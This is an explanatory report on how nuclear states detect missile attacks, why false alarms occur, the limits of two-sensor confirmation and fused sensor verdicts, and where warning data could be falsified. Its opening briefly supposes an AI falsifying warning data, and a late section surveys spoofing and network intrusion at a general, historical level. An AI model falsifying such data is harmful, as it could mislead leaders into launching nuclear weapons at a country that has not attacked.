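# Nuclear postures that resist false warning of attack, from two-sensor confirmation to de-alerting

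## How does a nuclear state learn that it is under attack?

Early warning means detecting a missile attack and reporting it to national leaders while the missiles are still in flight. The satellites, radars, processing centres and people that do this are part of a larger system, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which also carries a leader's orders to the forces. The United States and Russia keep some nuclear missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning, so that an incoming strike cannot destroy them on the ground. A president who launched them on warning would be acting on data alone, before any weapon had exploded.

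If the data were wrong, a president who launched in response would start the war that the missiles exist to deter. Wrong data can come from a broken part, an operator's mistake, or a human or AI that falsifies them. The term "corrupted warning" covers all three.

On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 in the morning, a faulty circuit caused a false missile warning at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. The circuit, part of a communications device, was putting 2s in place of zeros in a message that normally reported no missiles. A screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed Soviet land-based missiles, and later a screen at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched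 missiles too. No satellite or radar had detected anything. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, and no one convened the conference that would have brought in President Jimmy Carter. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), reconstructed the night in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

Had the missiles been real, Carter would have had very little time. Eight months earlier a coastal radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine, and the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military aide at the White House. Odom said afterwards that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", a remark that appears in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. (The Archive, at George Washington University, publishes declassified documents.)

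### From the missile's plume to the warning centre

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), only the United States discloses details of its warning satellites, so outsiders can follow only the American warning chain step by step.

The first warning of a missile attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the hot plume that a ballistic missile produces while its motors burn, during the first few minutes of flight. Most of these satellites sit in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up, where each can watch a large part of the Earth continuously; others follow long elliptical orbits that give a better view of the far north. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, puts the first detection at one minute after launch in its timeline of a Russian attack. Computers compare the heat signature with those of missiles seen before.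 Other sources on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar signatures, so operators setting the system's sensitivity always have to balance the risk of missing a launch against the risk of being flooded with irrelevant reports.

The satellites send their data to relay stations on the ground, which pass it to a control station in Colorado, where computers and operators turn it into reports of events. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines the partly redacted 2011 instruction under which US Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, ran the system. ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation.) The instruction divides the job into detection, or picking an event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare; discrimination, or deciding whether the event threatens anyone; and notification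 of the command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the balance between doing these jobs well and sending spurious reports, but the potential for spurious reports "can never be eliminated".

Radar, the next sensor to detect an attack, bounces radio waves off the missile or warhead, so it does not depend on heat. The rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must detect an attack is called dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater described it as a long-standing and critical feature of the American design. The radars stand in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts and California, among other places. Those on the coasts should detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. Those in the north should detect land-based missiles several minutes later, and one further radar should detect the land-based missiles near the end of their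 flight.

Operators can use that order as a check. On 21 June 1978, a computer mistake in the last radar of the sequence set off a seven-minute alarm. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that an attack had been very unlikely from the start because that radar should have been among the last to report anything.

All of this goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. In 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars also sent data directly to three other command posts, while the remaining radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent out the results. Each route from a sensor to the people who decide is called a data stream. A duty officer at Strategic Air Command therefore had two sources of information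 about any submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD. On 3 June the phantom missiles appeared only in the information from NORAD.

Software now does much of the sorting. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe software that raises an alert when the data cross a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the American case, they write, it does so only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat.

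Other nuclear states have less capable warning systems, or did for most of their history. SIPRI reports that the Russian system had decayed so much by 2002 that its reliability was in doubt, and that Russia has since been rebuilding it with new satellites. China long relied on radars alone, but the US Defense Department said it had at least three warning satellites in 2022.

### The three conferences

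A warning that survives the first checks becomes a telephone call. Hart and Goldwater set out three levels.

A missile display conference links the duty officers of the command posts so that they can compare what their screens show. These conferences are routine. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 there were 3,703 for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 147 for detections that might have threatened North America. The conference ends when the NORAD commander judges whether the data show a threat. In the mid-1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director checked with sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon's command centre set up the conference.

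If the commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who can order early steps to protect the forces. Four of these conferences took place in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The president joins only at the highest level, the missile attack conference, and up to October 1980 no one had convened one for a real alarm.

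What moves an event upward? Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, give a tidy rule in their model of the process. One sensor system produces a display conference, a second sensor system that agrees with it produces a threat assessment conference, and a high-confidence judgement from NORAD produces a missile attack conference. The last of these steps matches the official paperwork fairly well. Under a White House notification table of 16 February 1977, which the National Security Archive has posted, a NORAD assessment of medium or high confidence turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference at once. (Medium was enough, so the real bar was lower than the one in the model.)

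The middle step does not match the record well. Of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list, one arose from a single radar that misread the falling rocket body. Another began when simulated attack data got into NORAD's computers by mistake, and a third came from the June 1980 chip failure, when no sensor had reported anything. The fourth concerned real missiles, which Soviet forces fired for training on the night of 14 March 1980. They launched four from submarines near the Kuril Islands, and Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. People escalated these events on their own judgement, sometimes for odd reasons. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference partly to make sure everyone knew that nothing was happening.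 The call still set off its own procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

The names have changed since. Hayes finds "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences in the 2011 instruction.

Carter rehearsed a missile attack conference on 6 October 1977, according to a reconstruction by the National Security Archive (2024). More than twenty people were on the line, and Carter's deputy national security adviser remembered the president asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. Carter also found the handbook of retaliation options too complicated and wanted a shorter checklist. Officials had abandoned an exercise that September because they could not get all the commanders onto a secure call. In another exercise, the duty officer forgot to call the White House switchboard in time. These problems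 suggest that assembling the conference takes minutes that a diagram of the chain leaves out, though they don't prove that the system would have failed in a real attack, since officials could have used ordinary telephone lines.

### How many minutes are left

Decision time is the interval between a report that leaders can act on and the last moment when a launch order would still save the threatened missiles. Its estimated length is the flight time minus the time needed for everything else that has to happen.

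A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and missiles fired from submarines closer to the US coast might arrive in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). In Global Zero's timeline, warning teams report their first level of confidence (none, medium or high) four minutes after launch. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation in Washington, the US launch procedure takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. NTI subtracts only these launch times from the 30 minutes to get a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. The two-minute figure matters more here because submarines hidden at sea do not need to fire quickly.

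| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile fired near the coast | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | about 30 min | about 15 min | official for 30 (Hart and Goldwater); congressional researchers for 15 |
| Detection and first assessment | −4 min | −4 min | analysts' estimate (Global Zero), applied here to both cases |
| US launch procedure | −2 min | −2 min | analysts' estimate (NTI) |
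| Left for radar confirmation, conference, briefing and decision | 24 min | 9 min | subtraction |
| Warning time reported to Carter in 1977 | 17 min | just over 5 min | official (National Security Archive) |
| Left for the leader | under 10 min | down to almost nothing | analysts' estimates (Congressional Research Service; Barrett and colleagues) |

The 24-minute figure in the left-hand column is much too high, because the subtraction assumes that radar confirmation and the conference take no time. The official figure from 1977, which gave Carter 17 minutes of warning from a 30-minute flight, is a better guide. It implies that about 13 minutes would pass before he could use the warning. The Congressional Research Service's figure of less than ten minutes has to cover the president's briefing, the choice among options and the decision itself.

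Missiles launched from submarines may leave leaders no time to decide. Barrett and colleagues allow for decision times of up to half an hour in an optimistic case and effectively zero when the missiles come from close by. Leaders would also have only the shorter time in a combined attack by submarine and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater warned that the submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived, so leaders could use the whole system only until the first missiles arrived.

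The last stage is quick by design, and no one can recall the missiles once they are launched. The president hears an assessment of the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command then explains the options for retaliation (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The president gives the order through equipment in the "football", a case that a military aide always carries nearby. Officers confirm that the order is genuine, but the president does not need their agreement or that of Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

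### What a leader can do with a warning

Launch on warning means launching after sensors indicate an attack but before any incoming weapon has exploded. It is meant to save weapons that cannot move, especially missiles in silos, from a counterforce strike, which is an attack aimed at destroying the other side's nuclear weapons.

Launch under attack is the official American term, but writers disagree on how it differs from launch on warning. An interactive timeline from NTI uses it for firing US missiles at any point after Russian missiles have left the ground and before they land, which makes the two terms synonyms. SIPRI calls them almost synonymous, but takes the American one to imply more confidence that the attack is real. Barrett and colleagues define launch on warning as requiring evidence from either satellites or radars, and launch under attack as requiring evidence from both.

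Waiting for the second family of sensors rules out more false alarms but leaves leaders less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that the United States and Russia hold to this stricter standard in calm periods and drop to the looser one in a crisis. They acknowledge that outsiders dispute what the two states really do. If the assumption is right, the two states require less evidence just when their leaders are most ready to believe that an attack has begun.

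The alternative is to ride out an attack, deciding whether and how to retaliate only after the first explosions. As long as leaders keep to this policy, a false report cannot set off a launch. The drawback is losing whatever the first strike destroys. The National Security Archive suggests that Carter's generals might have advised against riding out an attack in the 1977 exercise because silos, bomber bases and command centres were all highly vulnerable. By then, Strategic Air Command had already trained its missile crews to launch on warning.

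Whether a state can safely wait depends on its second-strike force, the weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that most people consider submerged missile submarines and mobile launchers the survivable parts of that force. Commanders and communications must also survive, or no one can order the submarines to fire.

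De-alerting means making physical or procedural changes, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, that make a prompt launch impossible and take hours, days or longer to reverse. It goes further than a promise to ride out an attack before retaliating, because a president can break that promise during a frightening phone call but cannot launch missiles that night if their warheads are in storage, whatever the warning screens show.

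### Three different faults

Most of the incidents above were false attacks, in which the warning system reports missiles that do not exist or are not coming. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 also counts, because although the sensors worked and the missiles were real, the mistake was about where they might land. The danger of a false attack is that a state will launch at a country that has not attacked it.

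In a hidden attack, the reverse of a false warning, the missiles are real but the warning system fails to report them or reports them too late. Global Zero expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected. After Carter's rehearsal, the Pentagon wrote further exercises in which the United States lost some of its sensors, one of them through sabotage of the satellites' links to the ground. The danger is that a state loses forces, or its leaders, without knowing that it should protect them.

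Guarding against one of these faults tends to worsen the other. Hayes quotes the 2011 instruction on the separate system that warns American troops abroad of short-range missiles. Commanders there have so little time that they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The system that serves the president is supposed to make the opposite choice and provide "unambiguous" warning. The instruction uses that word so often that Hayes thinks it comes close to self-deception. The two faults can also occur together. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers who recognized the false data of June 1980, but asked, without answering, whether the same officers could have coped with a real attack that began while false data concealed it.

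In the remaining case, the attack is real and the sensors detect it correctly, but leaders blame the wrong party. Warning sensors provide only part of the evidence needed for attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Barrett and colleagues consider a terrorist group that explodes a stolen or home-made nuclear bomb during a crisis between the United States and Russia, or that gets past one country's safeguards and launches its missiles at the other. Either attack could look like the work of the rival government. Checking a second kind of sensor or waiting for an explosion would not correct the mistake, because both would show only that the attack was real. Satellites and radars can show where in the ocean a missile was launched and where it is heading. Leaders need intelligence from outside the warning chain to learn whose submarine fired it and on whose orders, and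 gathering that intelligence may take much longer than the missile's flight.

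## How well do two kinds of sensor guard against an accidental false alarm?

Dual phenomenology is mainly a defence against false alarms, because an accident that makes a satellite appear to detect a missile will seldom make a radar appear to detect the same missile at the same moment. The physics behind this is sound, but some of the same computers and people later handle both data streams, and a mistake at that stage can look exactly like agreement between the sensors.

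### Sunlight and rockets

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the older American warning satellites worked. They swept a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the Earth every ten seconds. The detectors picked up only wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Sunlight reflected off the ground or low cloud crosses the lower atmosphere twice, so little of it reached the satellite at those wavelengths. A missile showed up once it had climbed to 10 or 15 kilometres, about a minute after a typical launch. The system then compared each patch of ground, roughly a kilometre across, with the same patch in the sweeps before and after. A missile would usually have moved to another patch within ten seconds, while most natural sources would hardly have moved.

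On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. Forden and colleagues think the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up so that clouds above the base reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and that the clouds were too high for the air above them to absorb the light. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, doubted the report because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. A radar could not have made the same error, because a glint of sunlight doesn't reflect radio waves.

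Radar errors come from solid objects, such as the research rocket that Russian radars tracked in January 1995. NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and it shed its stages and nose cone at heights and speeds much like those of an American submarine-launched Trident missile. Forden and colleagues believe that Russian leaders dismissed the alarm because their satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. But those satellites could not reliably observe the oceans, so they could rule out an attack by land-based missiles but not one by submarines.

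The rocket in the 1995 case was real and its motors were hot, so a satellite with a view of the launch site might have detected it as well. A reflection or a software fault should affect only one of two kinds of sensor, but both should detect a rocket, whoever fired it and for whatever reason. RAND, an American research organisation, mentions two developments that could make both satellites and radars show what looks like a real attack: the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries, and an American idea for putting conventional warheads on old intercontinental missiles. In such cases a second sensor increases confidence in the warning but adds no information about the purpose of the launch.

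### What the American instruction requires

The 2011 instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16, gives the fullest public account of how the United States applies the two-sensor rule. Strategic Command released the 111-page document in redacted form in 2018, and Hayes cautions that newer rules may have replaced it.

The instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to detect missile launches with both kinds of sensor. It rates each kind by how much of the threatened area it covers, as red (less than 25 per cent), yellow (25 to 74.9 per cent) or green (75 per cent or more). Two green ratings can still leave half the area without coverage by both kinds, which would happen if satellites and radars each covered exactly 75 per cent and their gaps fell in different places. (This example is calculated from the definitions, as the real coverage figures are secret.) When a satellite reports a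 launch and the radars find nothing, the officers can treat that as evidence of a false alarm only if the missile would have been inside a working radar's field of view by then.

Another safeguard is stereo viewing, in which two infrared satellites observe the same plume from different angles. This lets operators locate the missile in three dimensions and identify it better. The instruction requires stereo coverage of an entire area before the satellites that warn troops abroad can be rated green there. Stereo viewing should also help with reflections like the one in 1983, since a mirror-like glint that reaches one satellite will usually miss another. The Soviet Union seems to have drawn the same lesson. According to Forden and colleagues, from 1984 it kept a backup satellite in a different orbit so that at least one view of the American missile fields would be free of glare. But stereo viewing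 is a weaker test than dual phenomenology, because both satellites measure heat and a fault in the software that interprets heat could affect both.

People check the reports too. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system, which warns troops abroad, must take two actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. One person can do both, so this guards more against accidental release than against poor judgement. The Missile Warning Center then joins the users on a voice conference, works out whether the event is real and reads out a summary. If a report turns out to be false, the station that sent it must cancel it by data message and by voice. If the errors continue, the station can stop transmitting.

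In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second button press. This exception suits theatre warning, which is called "assured" warning in the instruction and puts speed ahead of certainty. But the stricter warning service for the president uses the same infrared satellites and control station. The station sends theatre data over one network and strategic data over another. Hayes worries that a fault or wrong setting in the shared equipment could spread from the theatre system to the strategic one. The instruction lists "event mistyping", or putting a missile in the wrong class, among the expected errors.

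The best public description of the checks on strategic warning is an older one, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant. It describes how a report passed through four offices inside NORAD's mountain headquarters. One telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether they had really detected a launch. Another compared the object with the more than 4,000 already known to be in space, a third reported on solar activity, and the fourth supplied intelligence.

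### A thousand possible threats, six alarms

How often did the system need these checks? Marsh obtained NORAD's own counts for 1977 to 1983.

| Year | Routine conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
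| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers met 999 times to evaluate a possible threat and referred six of those cases, about one in 170, to the next level of review.

Marsh gives three reasons why the rise from 43 to 255 need not mean that the system was getting worse: the United States had brought more sensitive sensors into use, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The zeros after 1980 may partly reflect a change in NORAD's practice following that year's false alarms. If the sensor site did not confirm a launch, officers would probably stop and look for a fault in their own equipment instead of calling in more senior people. Some events that would have counted as threat assessment conferences in 1979 may therefore not have been counted after 1980.

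Some of the six threat assessment conferences involved real objects, including the falling rocket body and the Soviet training missiles on Hart and Goldwater's list. Marsh is therefore wrong to treat all six as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch. The six are a mixture of sensor errors, computer faults and actual launches, so the counts do not show how often satellites and radars were wrong at the same time. No one has published comparable figures for recent years. Hayes reports that the satellite control station now detects between six and twenty missiles on a quiet shift, and can detect hundreds during a day of war in the Middle East or Ukraine.

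Marsh used these numbers to calculate how long the United States might expect to wait for an accidental nuclear war. If presidents would launch on a warning from one kind of sensor, she put the minimum wait at a year, because she counted about one false alarm a year (six in seven years is slightly fewer). If they required warnings from both kinds, an accidental war would happen only if a second false alarm began within 27 minutes of the first. The 27 minutes are a land-based missile's 30-minute flight minus the three minutes needed to carry out the launch order. The chance of such a second alarm in a given year is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an expected wait of about 19,500 years.

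A year later, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a very different answer in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They also used false-alarm data from NORAD, but concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. Much of the gap comes from their assumption that both superpowers would launch on warning, whereas Marsh's long wait depends on a president who insists on two kinds of sensor. Marsh had also objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey because it counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, when almost none qualified under her definition.

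The weak point in the 19,500-year figure is the assumption that the two false alarms are independent. Marsh states this assumption and says that her model leaves out human error and sabotage.

### What independence is worth

A simple example shows how much depends on that assumption. The figures are invented for ease of calculation. Suppose that a satellite stream and a radar stream each produce 100 false alarms a year, that each alarm lasts five minutes, and that the alarms in one stream have nothing to do with those in the other. A radar alarm overlaps a given satellite alarm if it starts at any time from five minutes before the satellite alarm starts to five minutes after, a window of ten minutes. The expected number of overlaps is then

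100 × 100 × 10 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.19 a year,

or about one every five years. Two rather poor sensors, each with a false alarm every three or four days, make a fairly good pair.

If one satellite alarm in a hundred has a cause that also sets off the radar stream, the total number of joint alarms rises from 0.19 to about 1.19 a year, and shared causes account for more than four-fifths of them. Such a shared cause is called a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes supposedly independent streams wrong together. Even if only one satellite alarm in about 500 had a shared cause, shared causes would produce as many joint alarms as coincidence does.

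Improving the individual sensors would still leave some risk, and more of it would come from causes the sensors share. If engineers halved the false alarms in both streams and the same one per cent still had a common cause, chance overlaps would fall to a quarter, or about 0.05 a year, but shared alarms would fall only by half, to 0.5 a year.

Joint false alarms from a shared cause would probably also be more convincing than ones that coincide by chance. Marsh notes that two independent false alarms would have to agree roughly on where the missiles came from and where they were going before anyone took them for the same attack. Most chance overlaps would not agree that well, but a training simulation that leaked into both data streams easily would, because the same imaginary missiles would appear in each.

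### Where the two streams meet

Processing is the most obvious thing the two kinds of sensor share. In the system that SI 534-16 describes, a communications processor takes in reports from the sensors and sends out the combined result. Each report arrives by two routes, a fast one and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the software deletes the duplicate. The second route protects against losing a message but not against a wrong one, since both routes carry the same report.

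Faults in shared equipment downstream of the sensors have caused some of the worst false alarms on record, including the one in June 1980. The remedy is to check the raw data from the sensors. When simulated attack data got into NORAD's computers in November 1979, officers found the mistake by looking at the raw satellite data, according to Forden and colleagues. This works only if the raw data remain available and someone has time to look at them.

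The two streams can share software even when their computers are separate. If two processing centres run the same program, or rely on the same list of known satellites and expected launches, an error in the program or the list will affect both. Outsiders cannot tell how much the present American system shares programs or lists in this way. Hayes notes that much of its data processing may have changed since 2011.

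The same warning centre and the same NORAD commander also interpret both the satellite and the radar reports, so an officer who already expects an attack may read both as signs of one. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) presents some evidence that the official procedure once built in this tendency. It cites the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive reports from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could produce that confidence.

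An intelligence warning can last for weeks, far longer than the five-minute glitch in the worked example. American forces spent 30 days at raised alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If an intelligence warning lasted that long, a sensor with 100 false alarms a year would produce about eight during it. Officers would dismiss most of them, as they dismissed nearly all the possible threats in Marsh's table, but they would do so without the protection that a second sensor is supposed to give.

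Blair also wrote that NORAD feared sabotage enough to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. Under that rule, a breakdown in one sensor and a false alarm in another could together count as confirmation. Blair was describing past practice, and no public document shows whether the rule still applies. If it does, or if officers would fall back on it under pressure, the two-sensor standard is weakest in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

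### When the second sensor reports

Confirmation is useful only if it arrives in time. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, worked out when the United States and Russia would each detect a range of attacks by the other. In most of his cases, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars about 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10.

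Geography accounts for most of the difference. The northern American radars are well forward of the targets they protect. Russian radars are much closer to the targets on Russian territory, and a radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), Podvig estimated that a radar near its target gives about ten minutes' warning of a land-based missile, while the American radars further north give up to twenty. The Soviet Union also never completed its radar network, so it could not follow the two-sensor principle strictly and relied more on its satellites.

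Submarines widen the gap in warning time. In 2006 Russia kept none near the American coast, and its submarine missiles would have needed about 25 minutes to arrive. Missiles from American submarines could reach Moscow in about 15 minutes or less. Russian satellites at the time could not detect launches from the Pacific, so only the radars could warn of an attack from there.

Marsh's older figures agree with Podvig's for land-based missiles. She expected the second kind of sensor to report 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, which leaves 20.5 to 24.5 minutes of a 30-minute flight. But when she was writing, Soviet submarines patrolled near the American coast, and the same delay leaves only 2.5 to 6.5 minutes of the 12-minute flight of a missile launched from one of them. Podvig's comfortable figure for the United States therefore depends on where Russian submarines patrol, and Barrett and colleagues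 noted reports in 2012 that these submarines were resuming regular patrols in international waters.

Russia has launched six satellites of a new type since 2015. Four of them may have been working in January 2026, according to *Early warning*, a web page from Podvig's project on Russian nuclear forces. Four should be enough to cover all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full set of ten. Outsiders have to infer the satellites' condition from their orbits and radio signals, and early in 2026 they disagreed about whether the satellites were working properly. Russia has also added radars, though the status of some was still unclear in August 2026.

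The new satellites probably help more with first detection than with confirmation. If they work, Russian leaders could learn of a submarine launch in the Pacific within a minute or two, instead of waiting for a radar. But confirmation still depends on the slower sensor, and a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Russia's 10 to 17 minutes may therefore have changed little, while the time its leaders would spend with only an unconfirmed satellite report has grown. On the American side, SI 534-16 records upgrades that let the northern radars support missile defence, but it describes their warning role as unchanged.

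Podvig doubted that better equipment would make Russia safer. He argued that Russian officers knew their system had decayed and would be slow to believe an alarm from it, whereas American officers trust theirs and might not question a false but credible warning. The United States could then have fewer serious false alarms than Russia and still run a higher overall risk of launching because of one. This concern is reasonable, but Podvig offers no measurements to support it, and the American officers on duty in June 1980 disbelieved their screens within minutes. It is harder to say whether their successors would do the same after decades without a comparable public scare.

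### China and the fused verdict

China now has the equipment for dual phenomenology. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China was using infrared satellites and large radars to detect incoming missiles, so that it could strike back before the first warhead exploded. But China probably does not require its commanders to wait for confirmation from both kinds of sensor, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation article based on Chinese military and technical writing.

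Their main concern is sensor fusion, which means combining data from several sensors into one computed verdict. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, can keep the system working if a sensor fails, and gives a faster answer. But it can hide the sensors' separate verdicts. Suppose a computer scores each sensor's data from 0 to 1 and reports an attack when the average passes 0.6. A satellite score of 0.98 and a radar score of 0.30 average 0.64, so the computer reports an attack. It would not do so under a two-sensor rule that required both scores to pass 0.6. An officer who sees only the 0.64 cannot tell that the radar score was so low.

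Real fusion systems are more complicated than averaging scores, and a designer can display each sensor's score separately or require both to pass. Richter and Tom accept that using fusion does not prove there is no two-sensor rule, but they found that Chinese researchers were mainly interested in speed and accuracy. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, for example, designed a system that fuses sensor data to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other Chinese analysts hope that AI will learn to tell real alarms from false ones, which would reduce errors without the delay of waiting for a second sensor.

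Some wider evidence supports this. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing a real attack. In 2025 China's National Defense University reported praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. However, a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden also agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the person in control could still be shown only a single number that combines the sensors' data.

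Richter and Tom say it is difficult to judge confidently. They name three things that would change their minds: evidence that fused results only advise commanders, separate algorithms that assess each kind of sensor, or more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders. They found few signs of any of these, but that is weak evidence, because journal articles describe what engineers would like to build, which may not match the rules in a command post. The United States kept SI 534-16 out of public view for seven years and then released it with parts blacked out, so outsiders would not expect to find the Chinese equivalent in a technical journal.

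## How could warning data be falsified, and what does AI change?

A deceiver can choose where false data enters the warning system, whereas an accident introduces it wherever something breaks. A deceiver can also wait for a crisis, when officers already half expect an attack. The point of entry matters for every safeguard because it determines how hard the deception is to carry out and how many data streams it can falsify at once.

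The table traces how a report of an attack travels from the outside world to the leader. The entries on reach are inferences from public descriptions of the American warning chain, because governments do not publish the weak points in their warning systems.

| Where the false data enter | Access the deceiver needs | Streams reached |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | None to the warning system, but the means to stage a real event | Every sensor with the event in view |
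| Sensor | A way to mislead or enter one satellite or radar | Usually one |
| Network and processing | Entry to a guarded computer system, its links or its suppliers | Every stream that passes through it |
| Display | Entry to the equipment of one command post | Everything shown there, but nothing elsewhere |
| Human and open-source reports | None to the warning system, but a way to reach leaders or analysts | No sensor stream, though it can affect how people read all of them |

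### From the sky to the screen

A state can falsify warning data without hacking by staging a physical event for the sensors to detect. On the night before the D-Day landings in June 1944, British aircrews dropped foil over the Channel so that German radars would show invasion fleets where there were none. A state that can launch rockets could try something similar on a modern warning system, doing deliberately what the Norwegian research rocket did by accident in 1995. But imitating a large attack would take many real rockets, and the sensors would show where they came from.

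There is good evidence that states have deceived individual sensors. In the early 1960s, the CIA made nonexistent aircraft appear on Soviet radars in a programme called Palladium. Eugene Poteat, a CIA engineer who worked on it, later described an operation near Cuba in which fighters took off to intercept one of the false aircraft, in an account the CIA published. But the CIA was trying to find out how sensitive the radars were, and they were air-defence radars, which are not used to warn of intercontinental missiles.

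*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an attacker would need a separate way into each type of sensor to mislead a whole network like this, and that computers comparing many sensors can discard a reading that doesn't match the others. This argument is strongest for a large and varied network, but strategic missile warning still depends on rather few sensors, especially in Russia.

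The article treats the processing centres as a much bigger worry. Digital networks have multiplied the sensors but concentrated the analysis of their data. A centre can therefore keep working when it loses a few sensors, but an intruder inside it could affect everything that passes through. An intruder might try to disable the building, for instance by attacking its power supply, but backup generators and manual substitutes should limit the damage. Interfering with the communications links is difficult and often requires someone to be physically present. The article rates false or altered data as the most dangerous threat, because the centre would go on working and its staff would have no obvious reason to doubt the data. If operators discovered even small alterations, they might stop trusting anything the system reported and dismiss a real attack.

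An intruder inside NORAD's computers could have done on purpose what stray simulation data did there by accident in November 1979.

The best-known claim of an intrusion into a military warning network concerns Israel's air strike of 6 September 2007 on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Journalists soon reported that Israel had broken into the Syrian air-defence network and made its radars show an empty sky. Other accounts credit ordinary jamming and the bombing of a radar site. Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018 but has not confirmed how its aircraft got through. The case is therefore weak evidence of such an intrusion, though many specialists find the claim plausible.

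The evidence on Stuxnet is far better. This computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, an engineer who analyzed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the machines, so the operators' screens showed the plant running normally. Journalists have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel. Neither country has officially admitted making it, but other researchers have examined the same code.

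The plant's control network had no internet connection, so Stuxnet is also evidence that isolating a network does not keep out a determined state. It more closely resembles hiding an attack than faking one, because the replayed readings concealed what was really happening. Faking a missile attack would be harder in at least one respect, because the false missiles would have to move plausibly from minute to minute and match what other command posts saw, including any data they received directly from the sensors.

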